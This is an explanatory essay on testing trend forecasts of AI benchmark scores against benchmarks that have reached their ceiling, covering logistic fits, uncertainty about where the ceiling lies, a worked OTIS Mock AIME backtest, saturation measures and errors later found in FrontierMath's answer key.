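# Testing forecasts of AI benchmark scores on benchmarks that have reached their ceiling

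## Benchmark forecasts, ceilings and backtests

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks can be exam questions, programming jobs or puzzles, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Because the tasks stay the same, the scores of successive models form a record of progress. To predict what AI will be able to do in a year or two, people often fit a curve to the scores so far and extend it to later dates, a method called trend extrapolation.

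Forecasters have to wait until next year to check a forecast of next year's score, but they can test forecasts now on older benchmarks. On many of these, the best models already score about as high as any model can, so the record covers the full rise from the first low scores to the ceiling. A forecaster can pick an earlier date, make a forecast using only the scores available by then, and compare it with what happened.

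Several groups have a use for such forecasts. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, wanted to estimate when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) will reach critical capability thresholds, so that society can prepare. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, wrote a template safety framework for AI developers that includes the heading "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", meaning tiers of risk. Regulators use benchmarks too. In the slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, on which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, as an example of a decision that benchmarks drive. A small community of forecasters is also interested in the scores for their own sake. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group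 that tracks AI trends, covers a survey whose respondents predicted benchmark scores for 2025.

### The frontier score and its S-curve

New models vary in quality, so a forecaster must first decide which models' scores to use. The usual choice is the frontier score, the best score any model had reached on the benchmark by a given date. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, computes it as a running maximum over all models, so it never falls. Pimpale and colleagues similarly keep a model only if no earlier model scored higher. They prefer the frontier to the average because the best models determine what people can automate at a given time and are the most likely to bring new risks.

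Frontier scores have a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score expected from random guessing, which is about 25% on questions with four options, 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task, and close to zero where the model must write out an answer. The nominal ceiling is the highest score the scoring rule allows, usually 100%. The effective ceiling, the highest score attainable in practice, is often lower. A model loses marks for correct answers when the answer key is wrong. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that such mislabelled examples can make a perfect score impossible for even the best hypothetical model.

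Between floor and ceiling, scores tend to trace S. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an account for general readers, explains the shape with three cases. A model far too weak for the benchmark scores at the floor, and so does a model that is weaker still. A model far too strong scores near the ceiling, and so does a stronger one. Only in the middle does extra capability bring extra points. In the technical paper of the same name, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write this as

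score = σ(a(k − d))

where k is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope a depends on how widely the tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and models go from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything over a short range of capability.

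Time does not appear in that formula. To get a curve over time one also needs to know how fast the frontier moves, and Ho and colleagues found that it moves fairly steadily. On a scale that they built from 38 benchmarks and 179 models, frontier capability rose roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. Putting a straight line, k = k₀ + gt, into the formula gives a logistic curve, which in its general form is

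p(t) = C/(1 + exp(−b(t − m)))

Here p(t) is the frontier score at time t and C is the ceiling. The midpoint m is the date when the score reaches half its ceiling and growth begins to slow. The growth rate b sets how steep the S-curve is. In the terms of the capability model, b = a × g and m = (d − k₀)/g, so scores rise faster on a benchmark whose tasks are similar in difficulty, or in a period when the frontier advances quickly. For example, with a ceiling of 100% and b = 1.6 per year, the score rises by bC/4 = 40 percentage points a year around the midpoint and takes about two years and nine months to go from 10% to 90%.

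This version of the curve has a floor of zero. For a multiple-choice benchmark with floor F, the forecaster instead uses p(t) = F + (C − F)/(1 + exp(−b(t − m))). The midpoint is then halfway between the floor and the ceiling, which is 62.5% for four-option questions with a ceiling of 100%.

An S is awkward to fit by eye, but a simple transformation straightens it. The logit of a score p, written as a fraction, is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. If C = 1 and the floor is zero, the odds on a logistic curve are p/(1 − p) = exp(b(t − m)), and taking the logarithm of both sides leaves

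logit(p) = b(t − m)

which is a straight line with slope b that crosses zero at the midpoint. A forecaster can convert the scores to logits, lay a ruler through them, extend the line and convert back. The logit also changes which steps look large. Going from 1% to 10% is as big a move on this scale as going from 50% to 92%, because the odds grow elevenfold both times. If the ceiling is below 1, the same trick works on p/C, but then the forecaster has to know C, and early scores hardly reveal it.

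Krakauer fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S) and a straight line to the frontier scores on each of five benchmarks. He chose between them with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so lower values are better. The logistic curve did best on MMLU, with an estimated ceiling of 94%, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with an estimated ceiling of 92%. The straight line did best on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the Gompertz curve did best, but its ceiling was an impossible 104%. Only MATH clearly favoured one shape, with 36.0 for the line against 43.5 for the logistic and 44.8 for the Gompertz. On GPQA Diamond the line did clearly worse, at 29.6, but the two S-shaped curves practically tied, at 16.7 for the logistic and 16.8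 for the Gompertz. With seven to ten frontier scores per benchmark, one could not expect much clearer results. There is a reason to use the logistic curve, and it is a sensible default, but forecasters should treat it as tentative.

### Saturation and stagnation

Benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, according to Epoch AI. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models' scores are both statistically indistinguishable from one another and close to the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. By the paper's measure, nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks show high or very high saturation.

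The first condition depends on a convention about noise. Akhtar and colleagues compare the best model with the fifth best, and count the two as alike if the gap is smaller than about two standard errors. Suppose the best model scores 93% and the fifth 90% on a test of 10,000 questions. Under the textbook formula, any gap above 0.8 points counts as a difference, so the two models clearly differ. But the study replaces the number of questions in each test with its square root, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating, so 10,000 questions count as 100. This raises the threshold to 7.7 points, and the two models count as alike.

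The second condition is even harder to apply, because the ceiling is seldom known. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in its place, and they acknowledge that their index can therefore be high for a benchmark on which every model does badly. Forecasters need to distinguish this kind of stagnation from saturation, because stagnant scores can still rise, sometimes abruptly. Akhtar and Reuel give the example of ARC-AGI V1, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which models clustered at low scores until new kinds of model did much better.

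Ott and colleagues had made a similar distinction four years earlier, after collecting results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. They attribute flat stretches to a benchmark reaching its ceiling, the technology stalling, or researchers losing interest and no longer submitting results. They also used a clustering algorithm to sort 1,079 score histories by shape. In 460 of them the best score grew more or less continuously, in 378 it rose early and then flattened, and in 241 it stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. The last group is large enough to make extending a flat line risky, but it is hard to interpret because an ordinary S-curve also starts with a long flat stretch before rising steeply.

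### Hiding the later scores

In a backtest, the forecaster makes a forecast using only the data available at a past date and compares it with what followed. This cutoff date is the forecast origin, and the time from it to the date being forecast is the horizon. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, a guide to forecasting software, calls the data before the cutoff the training set and the data after it the holdout. The forecaster fits the curve to the training set and uses the holdout only to measure the error, which Hyndman, in *tsCV*, the manual page for another forecasting tool, defines as the actual value minus the forecast.

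The OTIS Mock AIME, a set of problems in the style of an American high-school mathematics competition, is a convenient example. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the floor, the score expected from guessing, is practically zero. The table below lists most of the record-setting scores in Epoch AI's data by model release date, alongside two forecasts. Both forecasts come from a straight line fitted by least squares to the logits of all frontier scores before the origin, with the ceiling set at 100%.

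| Model | Release | Frontier score | Forecast from end of August 2024 | Forecast from end of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1% | used in fit | used in fit |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 3% | used in fit | used in fit |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 5% | used in fit | used in fit |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 7% | used in fit | used in fit |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 10% | used in fit | used in fit |
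| o1-mini | September 2024 | 47% | 12% | used in fit |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73% | 18% | used in fit |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84% | 27% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 91% | 38% | 85% |

At the end of August 2024 the forecaster has five scores, which lie close to a line with a slope of 1.6 per year on the logit scale. The line crosses 50% in late November 2025. The frontier crossed 50% about a year sooner, between September and December 2024, and the forecast for eleven months ahead is 53 points too low. The o1 models, OpenAI's first reasoning models, work through a problem at length before answering, and they changed the growth rate that the fit had assumed to be constant. A forecast made four months later, after the jump, uses the same method with two more scores and misses the August 2025 result by only 6 points.

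The August origin is about the least favorable one available. Ho and colleagues say the same of the cutoff in their own test, the start of September 2024, which they chose because reasoning models were about to arrive. A single origin can just as easily make a method look too good, and Svetunkov warns that one outlier or sudden shift can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one. Also, no forecaster in August 2024 could have had exactly the five scores in this example. The benchmark's full name is OTIS Mock AIME 2024–2025, so Epoch must have tested GPT-4 on it long after March 2023.

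A benchmark near its ceiling suits backtesting because the forecaster knows the outcome for every origin and every horizon. The forecaster can cut off the data when the best score was 5%, 20% or 60% and compare the errors. The ceiling can also be measured, whereas someone forecasting in the middle of the climb has to guess it. On a live benchmark, the upper part of the curve does not exist yet, so a backtest can cover only short horizons. Two curves that agree on all the scores so far may diverge next year, and there is no data yet to choose between them.

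Restricting the test to saturated benchmarks introduces selection bias, because it leaves out benchmarks on which progress stalled before scores reached the top. A forecaster who always predicted a steep climb would do better on such a sample than in general.

The two columns of forecasts use the same benchmark and method, with origins four months apart, but one of them is nearly useless. How far can a forecaster trust early scores? How could someone with the five scores from August 2024 have known that they were too few, when they fit a line so closely?

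## Theory and simulation: what early scores can reveal

A straight line through five logits is good evidence about the growth rate in the months that the scores cover but poor evidence about later growth, and more scores from the same months would not help much with that. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that a sigmoid (any S-shaped curve) fitted to part of a rise forecasts the rest badly unless the data run from before the midpoint to after it. They had epidemics, oil production and the spread of technologies in mind. Unlike epidemiologists, benchmark forecasters know the nominal ceiling in advance, which helps a lot provided that the effective ceiling is not much lower.

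### Growth and damping

Sandberg and colleagues describe a sigmoid by its speed of growth:

y′ = b × H(y) × y

Here y is the current level, y′ is the speed at which it rises, b is the growth rate (their k), and C is the ceiling (their L). H(y) is the damping term, which is 1 when y is close to zero and falls to 0 as y approaches C. As long as H stays near 1, y grows exponentially, by about the same percentage every month. In a logistic curve, H(y) = 1 − y/C, the fraction of the ceiling still left to climb.

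Early scores are good for estimating b, because b is almost the only thing that affects them. Suppose the frontier has gone from 3% to 8%. H has fallen from 0.97 to 0.92 if the ceiling is 100%, and from 0.94 to 0.84 if it is 50%. To tell which ceiling is right, a forecaster would have to work out from a handful of noisy scores whether monthly growth has slowed by a twentieth or a tenth.

With perfect data this would not matter. A logistic curve has three unknowns, and three exact values are enough to find them. Sandberg and colleagues grant this, but they point out that nobody can be sure the damping is logistic in the first place. They give the example

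H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/C)

Below half the ceiling, 2 − 2y/C is greater than 1, so H is exactly 1 and growth is purely exponential. Damping starts at C/2 and stops growth completely at C. Four such curves with the same starting value and growth rate but ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are all identical until y reaches 0.25. Even infinitely many error-free measurements from below C/2 cannot determine C.

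Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability, meaning whether data can determine a curve's parameters. *Think before you fit* (2025), a guide for biologists who build models, distinguishes structural identifiability (whether a parameter can be learned in principle) from practical identifiability (whether it can be learned from the available data). The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable from early data, but barely identifiable in practice. With the min(1, 2 − 2y/C) curve, the ceiling is not even structurally identifiable from early data.

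Sandberg and colleagues argue that assuming a logistic curve, which has few parameters, gives only "spurious certainty". They simulated two epidemics in a population with a small group (10%) and a large group (90%). In one epidemic, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group were immune, and everybody became infectious after a day. In the other, 10% of the small group and nobody in the large group was immune, but people in the large group took ten days to become infectious. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions could behave in the same way. Weak models earn nearly all their points on the easy questions, so their scores are little help in predicting when models will solve the hard ones.

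Even if the curve is logistic, the timing of the data matters. An imaginary benchmark with a ceiling of 100%, a growth rate of 0.15 a month and a midpoint at month 24 has a starting frontier score of 2.7%. The table shows how much lower its expected score would be if either the growth rate or the ceiling were 10% lower and the starting score stayed the same. It uses the version of the logistic formula in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, which has the starting value in place of the midpoint.

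| Month | Expected score | Drop if growth rate is 10% lower | Drop if ceiling is 10% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.3% | 0.9 points | 0.05 points |
| 24 | 50.0% | 8.9 points | 2.6 points |
| 48 | 97.3% | 2.7 points | 9.5 points |

On a test of 200 questions, 0.05 points is a tenth of a question. Nobody could detect a lower ceiling from that, yet by month 48 the lower ceiling makes a difference of nearly ten points. Sandberg and colleagues cite a study that found the same pattern in a sigmoid growth model. Early data are sensitive to the growth rate and hardly at all to the ceiling, and this reverses after the midpoint. *Differential methods for assessing sensitivity in biological models* describes a similar pattern in a simulated tumour, where the cells' birth rate mattered most around day 200 of 1,000 and the tumour's maximum size mattered later.

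### Simulated forecasts

In a simulation the true ceiling is known, so we can check how well a method estimates it. Sandberg and colleagues used a logistic curve with a growth rate of 1, a midpoint at time 0 and a ceiling of 1. They sampled it at times −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1, when the true values are about 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.27, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. That standard deviation is at least as large as the true values at the first three points.

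They then estimated the ceiling, whose true value was 1, by a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior (a distribution over the values considered possible beforehand) and reweights it by how well each value fits the data. Over 500 repetitions of the whole exercise, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the method also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. They conclude that knowing the growth rate helps.

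The choice of prior makes these averages look better than they should. The prior for the ceiling was uniform between 0 and 2, so a forecaster who ignored all five points and reported its mean, 1, would have been exactly right in all 500 trials. An average of 1.04 therefore cannot show that five points and a known growth rate are enough to find the ceiling. A better test would use a prior from 0 to 10 and check whether the estimate still comes out near 1. Knowing the growth rate also made the estimates scatter more, with a standard deviation of 0.19 instead of 0.14. When this scatter is combined with the error in the average, the typical miss is about the same, 0.19 with the growth rate known and 0.18 without. The paper warns that the uncertainty in any single trial is far larger than the averages suggest.

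*Trying to fit a logistic curve*, a short blog post, tests the same curve with the same amount of noise but no prior. With 16 points at random times between −5 and −2, by which time the curve has reached 12%, the fitting software found no answer. It also failed when the points ran up to time 0, the midpoint. With points up to time 2, where the curve has reached 88%, the fits worked, but the estimated ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With points up to time 3, or 95%, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. Adding more points narrowed these ranges but did not make the failed fits work. The post concludes that a few points spread across the curve are better than many at one end.

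A reader who commented on the post used 10,000 points from the early part of the curve to estimate the growth rate to within about 5%. The ceiling and midpoint remained poorly determined, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives nearly the same early curve. When the reader fixed the ceiling and growth rate at their true values, the early points were enough to locate the midpoint.

In the largest of these exercises, which is also older, Modis (1994) ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data for *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. The resulting rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error on the ceiling will be below 20% with 90% confidence. For a benchmark with a true ceiling of 100%, a forecaster who has seen half of the curve would therefore estimate a ceiling between 80%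 and 120%, with 90% confidence.

Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, adds that fitted curves tend to err by underestimating the ceiling. After 15,000 to 20,000 fits to real data, Modis found that the curves flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. As a remedy, Modis fits the data several times with different weights and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling, usually the one that weights recent data most. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis called this bad luck, since it was within the stated error.

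Given this, the 104% ceiling that Krakauer obtained for HumanEval is not surprising. Each S-curve in that analysis had four free parameters fitted to at most ten frontier scores. The Akaike criterion ranks whole curves, so it cannot show whether the data determine a particular parameter. That requires an identifiability analysis, as *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* points out.

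### Turning points that seem close

Sandberg and colleagues warn that a sigmoid may have been fitted too early if its estimated midpoint is near the present and its estimated ceiling is about twice the current level. These two signs occur together in a logistic curve because the level at the midpoint is half the ceiling.

Part of the explanation is the tendency Modis noticed. If growth slows slightly in the last few points, perhaps by chance, a curve that bends there fits well. Sandberg and colleagues also give a more abstract reason. The current level is the only scale in the data, so twice that level is a reasonable guess for the ceiling if one knows nothing else about it. When they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic each day, the estimated midpoint moved forward with the forecast date until the real midpoint, around day 20.

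Peak oil is a real example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues collected later predictions of the world peak and found that new ones kept placing it in the near future, while production went on rising. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives two more cases in which forecasts always show a trend about to level off: the fall in birth rates, in United Nations projections, and the growth of solar power.

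Waiting until growth visibly slows is not a safe remedy either. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spanish Covid-19 data up to 29 March 2020. The curve was already bending under the lockdown, but the model gave only a 26% chance that the measures would bring the epidemic to a peak. Its 95% range ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. The peak came around 18 April, after the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March. Repeating the exercise on error-free artificial data still produced a wide range of possible futures.

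The usual solution is to use knowledge from outside the data series. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreak in Brazil, found that estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilized only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes are scarce in Brazil from May onwards, so the turning point probably had to come before then. Fixing it at a plausible date stabilized the estimates.

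Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound, except in processes where damping sets in quickly at low levels, for which the estimate is more likely an upper bound. A benchmark forecaster can use the two warning signs as checks, but they don't catch every bad forecast. The August 2024 forecast of OTIS Mock AIME scores showed neither sign, since it fixed the ceiling at 100% and put the midpoint fifteen months away. It failed because the growth rate, which early data are supposed to estimate well under this theory, changed.

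### A benchmark with 200 questions

This example uses the imaginary benchmark from above (b = 0.15 a month, m = 24), now with 200 questions and a ceiling that the forecaster knows. The logit of 90% is 2.20, so the frontier reaches 90% at month 24 + 2.20/0.15 = 38.6. A forecaster who does not know b or m has to estimate this date from early scores.

Suppose first that the forecaster has three scores, from months 0, 4 and 8. The expected values are 2.7%, 4.7% and 8.3%, or about 5, 9 and 17 right answers. Actual scores will differ from these by chance. On the logit scale, a score p on a test of n questions has a standard error of about

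1/√(n p(1 − p))

which is 0.44 at month 0 and 0.26 at month 8. With three evenly spaced points, the slope of the least-squares line is the last logit minus the first, divided by the 8 months between them. (The middle point affects only the height of the line.) The standard error of the slope is therefore √(0.44² + 0.26²)/8 = 0.064, and the forecaster's estimate is 0.15 ± 0.064.

The line passes through the average of the three logits, which is −3.0 at month 4, and must rise 5.2 units from there to reach 90%. At the true slope this takes 34.6 months, which again gives month 38.6. At a slope one standard error higher (0.214), it takes 24 months, so the forecast is month 28. At a slope one standard error lower (0.086), it takes 60 months, so the forecast is month 64. These figures hold the average of the three logits fixed. That average is also uncertain, but only by about 0.2, which moves the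 date by less than a month and a half.

The range is lopsided, about 10 months on the early side and 25 on the late side, because the forecaster divides by the slope. Doubling the slope makes the date 17 months earlier, while halving it makes the date 35 months later. At two standard errors, the range runs from month 23 to around month 230. At 99% confidence, the interval for the slope includes zero, and a flat line never reaches 90%, so there is no latest date. Reporting the date as "plus or minus" some number of months hides this long late tail, so it is better to give the two ends separately.

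The next table repeats the calculation for other sets of scores.

| Months of the scores | Expected scores | Slope and standard error | Range for reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8 | 3% to 8% | 0.15 ± 0.064 | month 28 to 64 |
| 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 3% to 35% | 0.15 ± 0.019 | month 36 to 43 |
| 12, 16, 20 | 14% to 35% | 0.15 ± 0.031 | month 35 to 45 |
| 20, 24, 28 | 35% to 65% | 0.15 ± 0.026 | month 36 to 42 |

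Six scores give a much better forecast than three, but three scores around the midpoint do slightly better than the six. Scores near 50% are less noisy on the logit scale, with a standard error of 0.14 instead of 0.44 at the start. They are also closer to the target, so the line has to rise only 2.2 units and an error in the slope affects the forecast less. To do as well with scores from months 0, 4 and 8, the forecaster would need a test about 33 times as long, with 6,600 questions.

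All the ranges in the table are optimistic. The standard-error formula relies on a normal approximation, which works poorly when a model gets only about five answers right. About once in 220 tries, a model with a true score of 2.7% would get no answers right, and the logit of zero is undefined. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars, which rely on the same kind of approximation (the central limit theorem), tend to be much too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

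A larger problem is that the calculation assumes that the only noise is random variation from the questions and that b never changes. The August 2024 forecast has a slope of 1.6 a year, or 0.13 a month, which is close to the slope in this example. At that rate, the jump to o1-mini's score, which took two months, would have taken almost sixteen. The ranges in the table show only the error that would remain if both assumptions held, so the size of the errors on real benchmarks has to be measured.

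### A hidden ceiling

So far the effective ceiling has been 100%. Early scores do not reveal whether it is really some lower value C, as a short derivation shows. The true curve is

p(t) = C/(1 + exp(−b(t − m)))

Long before the midpoint, exp(−b(t − m)) is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the denominator hardly matters:

p(t) ≈ C × exp(b(t − m)) = exp(b(t − m) + ln C)

The factor C can be absorbed into the date, because b(t − m) + ln C = b(t − m*), where

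m* = m − ln(C)/b

An early curve with ceiling C and midpoint m therefore looks like one with a ceiling of 100%, the same growth rate b and the midpoint m*. Since C is below 1, its logarithm is negative and m* is later than m. With C = 0.57 and b = 0.15, the shift is 0.562/0.15 = 3.7 months, so to a forecaster the low ceiling looks like a delay of that length.

The two curves are very close in the early months. At month 8 the true curve, with a ceiling of 57%, is at 4.7%, and the imitation, with a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint at month 27.7, is at 4.9%. The difference is a third of one question out of 200. A line through the exact logits for months 0, 4 and 8 would have a slope of 0.147 instead of 0.150. The standard error of the slope is 0.083, larger than before because the scores are lower. Up to month 18 the curves differ by less than the standard error of a single score. At month 24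 the gap is noticeable, with the true curve at 28.5% and the imitation at 36.3%.

By then the forecast may have been in circulation for more than a year. The imitation reaches 90% in month 42, when the true frontier is at 54% and has almost stopped rising. Even a forecast made with perfect knowledge of b and m* would be 36 points too high.

Unlike the error from noisy scores, this error would not shrink much with a longer test or a few more early models. The low ceiling makes early progress look late rather than slow, and a forecaster has no independent way of knowing when a benchmark's rise should have begun.

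### Is one third of the way enough?

Sandberg and colleagues discuss a simple rule that predictions from a fitted curve become reliable once the current level is above a third of the ceiling. The rule comes from Tátrai and Várallyay's *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (2020). For regions of China where the first outbreak was over, they fitted an S-curve to the first 10 days of case counts, then to the first 11, and so on, and compared each predicted total with the real one.

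After about ten days, the predicted totals were usually 10 to 50 times too high, the opposite of the low ceilings that Modis warned about. They then fell to realistic levels within 10 to 20 days. Tátrai and Várallyay judged how far along a fit was by dividing the predicted total by the latest count. They called the prediction reliable when this ratio, R, was below 3, meaning the latest count was more than a third of the predicted total.

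The rule is weaker than its summary suggests. "Reliable" meant that for R between 2 and 3 the predicted total was at most twice the real one. Even at R = 2, the prediction was too high by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. R is also calculated from the fitted ceiling, which is the number in doubt, so if the fit puts the ceiling far too low, R is small and the forecast passes.

This happened in the same paper, whose forecasts of 27 March 2020 include a total of 272,177 cases for the United States (R = 2.68) and 5,288 for Brazil (R = 1.55). These forecasts pass the rule, but each country went on to record tens of millions of cases. Tátrai and Várallyay had, however, assumed that testing and social behaviour would stay the same, and both changed. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the rule might be trustworthy only if the ceiling comes from independent evidence.

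The 200-question benchmark confirms this. Its six scores up to month 20 end at 35%, just above a third of the true ceiling. If the forecaster has to estimate the ceiling, growth rate and midpoint from these scores, the standard error of the ceiling estimate is about 130 percentage points, so the scores are compatible with almost any ceiling. If the forecaster correctly fixes the ceiling at 100%, the same six scores give the useful range of month 36 to 43.

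Even when the ceiling is known, forecasts become more precise gradually as scores rise, with no threshold at one third. With three scores, four months apart, the one-standard-error range for the date of reaching 90% is 36 months wide when the last score is 8%. It narrows to 22 months when the last score is 14%, 15 at 23%, 10 at 35%, 7 at 50% and 5 at 65%. Scores up to about one third are therefore enough for a forecaster who needs the date to within a year, but not for one who needs it to within six months.

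If the effective ceiling is hidden, the forecaster may apply the rule to the nominal ceiling instead. Suppose again that the effective ceiling is 57%, and that the frontier scores in months 18, 22 and 26 are 16%, 24% and 33%. The last score is about a third of the nominal ceiling, so the forecaster draws a line through the three logits and predicts 90% in month 52. But the frontier has already passed half the effective ceiling and will never get above 57%. The slope has fallen to 0.113 from 0.147 in the first eight months, but its standard error is 0.030, so the change could easily be chance. Going through the questions and checking the answer key is a surer way to find such a ceiling in time.

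## Which benchmarks saturate, and where their ceilings lie

To measure forecast errors on real benchmarks, a forecaster needs benchmarks whose scores have finished rising and a figure for each one's effective ceiling. The 60 language-model benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied are a good place to start looking, but they include some whose scores stalled below the ceiling as well as some that reached it. Forecasters depend on audits of the tasks to find the ceilings, and for two of the most closely watched benchmarks, those audits came about a year and a half after release.

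### Sixty language-model benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues began with 61 documents in which major AI developers reported their models' scores on a total of 190 benchmarks between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five documents and had a reasonably current leaderboard, then added some to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. The final 60 ranged in age from one month to nine and a half years.

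Their saturation index needs only the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of questions n. The first step is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, with √n in place of n:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n)

The index is then

exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

which is 1 if the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks are highly saturated, 14 of them very highly.

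On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the best model scores 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so the gap is 0.30 standard errors and the index is 0.92. If the formula used n itself, the standard error would be 0.7 points, the gap 1.4 standard errors and the index 0.14, which counts as low saturation even though five models score above 98%. In the study's own sensitivity check, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, after this change. Their rank order changed little (the correlation was 0.92), so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count of 29.

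LiveBench, a mixed test whose makers regularly replace the questions, seems to have stagnated. Its index is 0.99, although its best models score only about 79%. Anyone picking benchmarks for a backtest therefore has to check separately that the best score is near the ceiling.

Akhtar and colleagues recorded 14 properties of each benchmark and looked for those that predict the index. Age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects in a joint regression. The effect of age is modest, with 43% of benchmarks less than two years old saturated and 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend on its own is not statistically significant. The number of questions matters partly because the formula uses the standard error, which is smaller on longer tests. The MATH-500 scores would give an index of 0.76 on a test of 5,000 questions and 0.42 on one of 50,000. A longer test does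 separate the top models for longer, but this has little to do with how fast AI improves.

Benchmarks that experts wrote or selected were less saturated than others of similar age. Two of them, ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), remain unsaturated after years of use. Keeping the test data secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks do so, too few to rule out a fairly large effect. The answer format did not matter either. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant to saturation than English-only ones until the researchers adjusted for age, since the multilingual ones are 16 months younger on average.

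### What the completed curves look like

Krakauer compiled a grid of scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025, which shows how scores changed over time in a way that a leaderboard snapshot cannot. However, 58% of the cells are empty. Early models have no scores on benchmarks that did not exist yet, and developers have largely stopped reporting scores on older ones such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of common sense. Scores' final rise toward the ceiling, which matters a lot in a backtest, is therefore often poorly documented.

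Krakauer's curve fits cover only five of the 14 benchmarks, and no single shape fit best on all five. On most of them, the best curve was only narrowly ahead, as measured by Akaike weights. A curve whose Akaike value is Δ above the lowest has a weight proportional to exp(−Δ/2), and the weights of the competing curves add up to 100%.

| Benchmark | Frontier scores | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
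|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 40% | 36% | 23% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 31% | 22% | 47% |
| MATH | 9 | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| HumanEval | 10 | 30% | 53% | 17% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 51% | 49% | under 1% |

Even these weights overstate the support for the S-curves, because the Akaike criterion is biased towards complicated curves when data are scarce. The usual correction adds 2q(q + 1)/(n − q − 1) to each value, where n is the number of scores and q is the number of parameters, including the size of the noise. For MMLU this adds 60 to each S-curve, which has four parameters plus the noise, and only 8 to the line. After the correction, the straight line has the best value on all five benchmarks. It cannot be the true shape, since it soon passes 100%, but there are too few scores to tell which shape is right, even when they cover most of the climb. A backtest should therefore try several shapes, and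 the forecaster should get the floor and ceiling from somewhere other than the fit.

### Ceilings found late

FrontierMath shows how far off an assumed ceiling can be. It contains several hundred original problems written by mathematicians. Tiers 1–3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. Epoch AI launched it in November 2024, as Miller reported in *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* (2026). At launch, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems.

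In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. When Epoch released a corrected version a month later, the figure had risen to 42%. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

Epoch still uses the old scores in its index of general capability, where it assumes error rates of 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4. It rescales every benchmark so that guessing earns 0 and the highest possible score earns 1:

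adjusted score = (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

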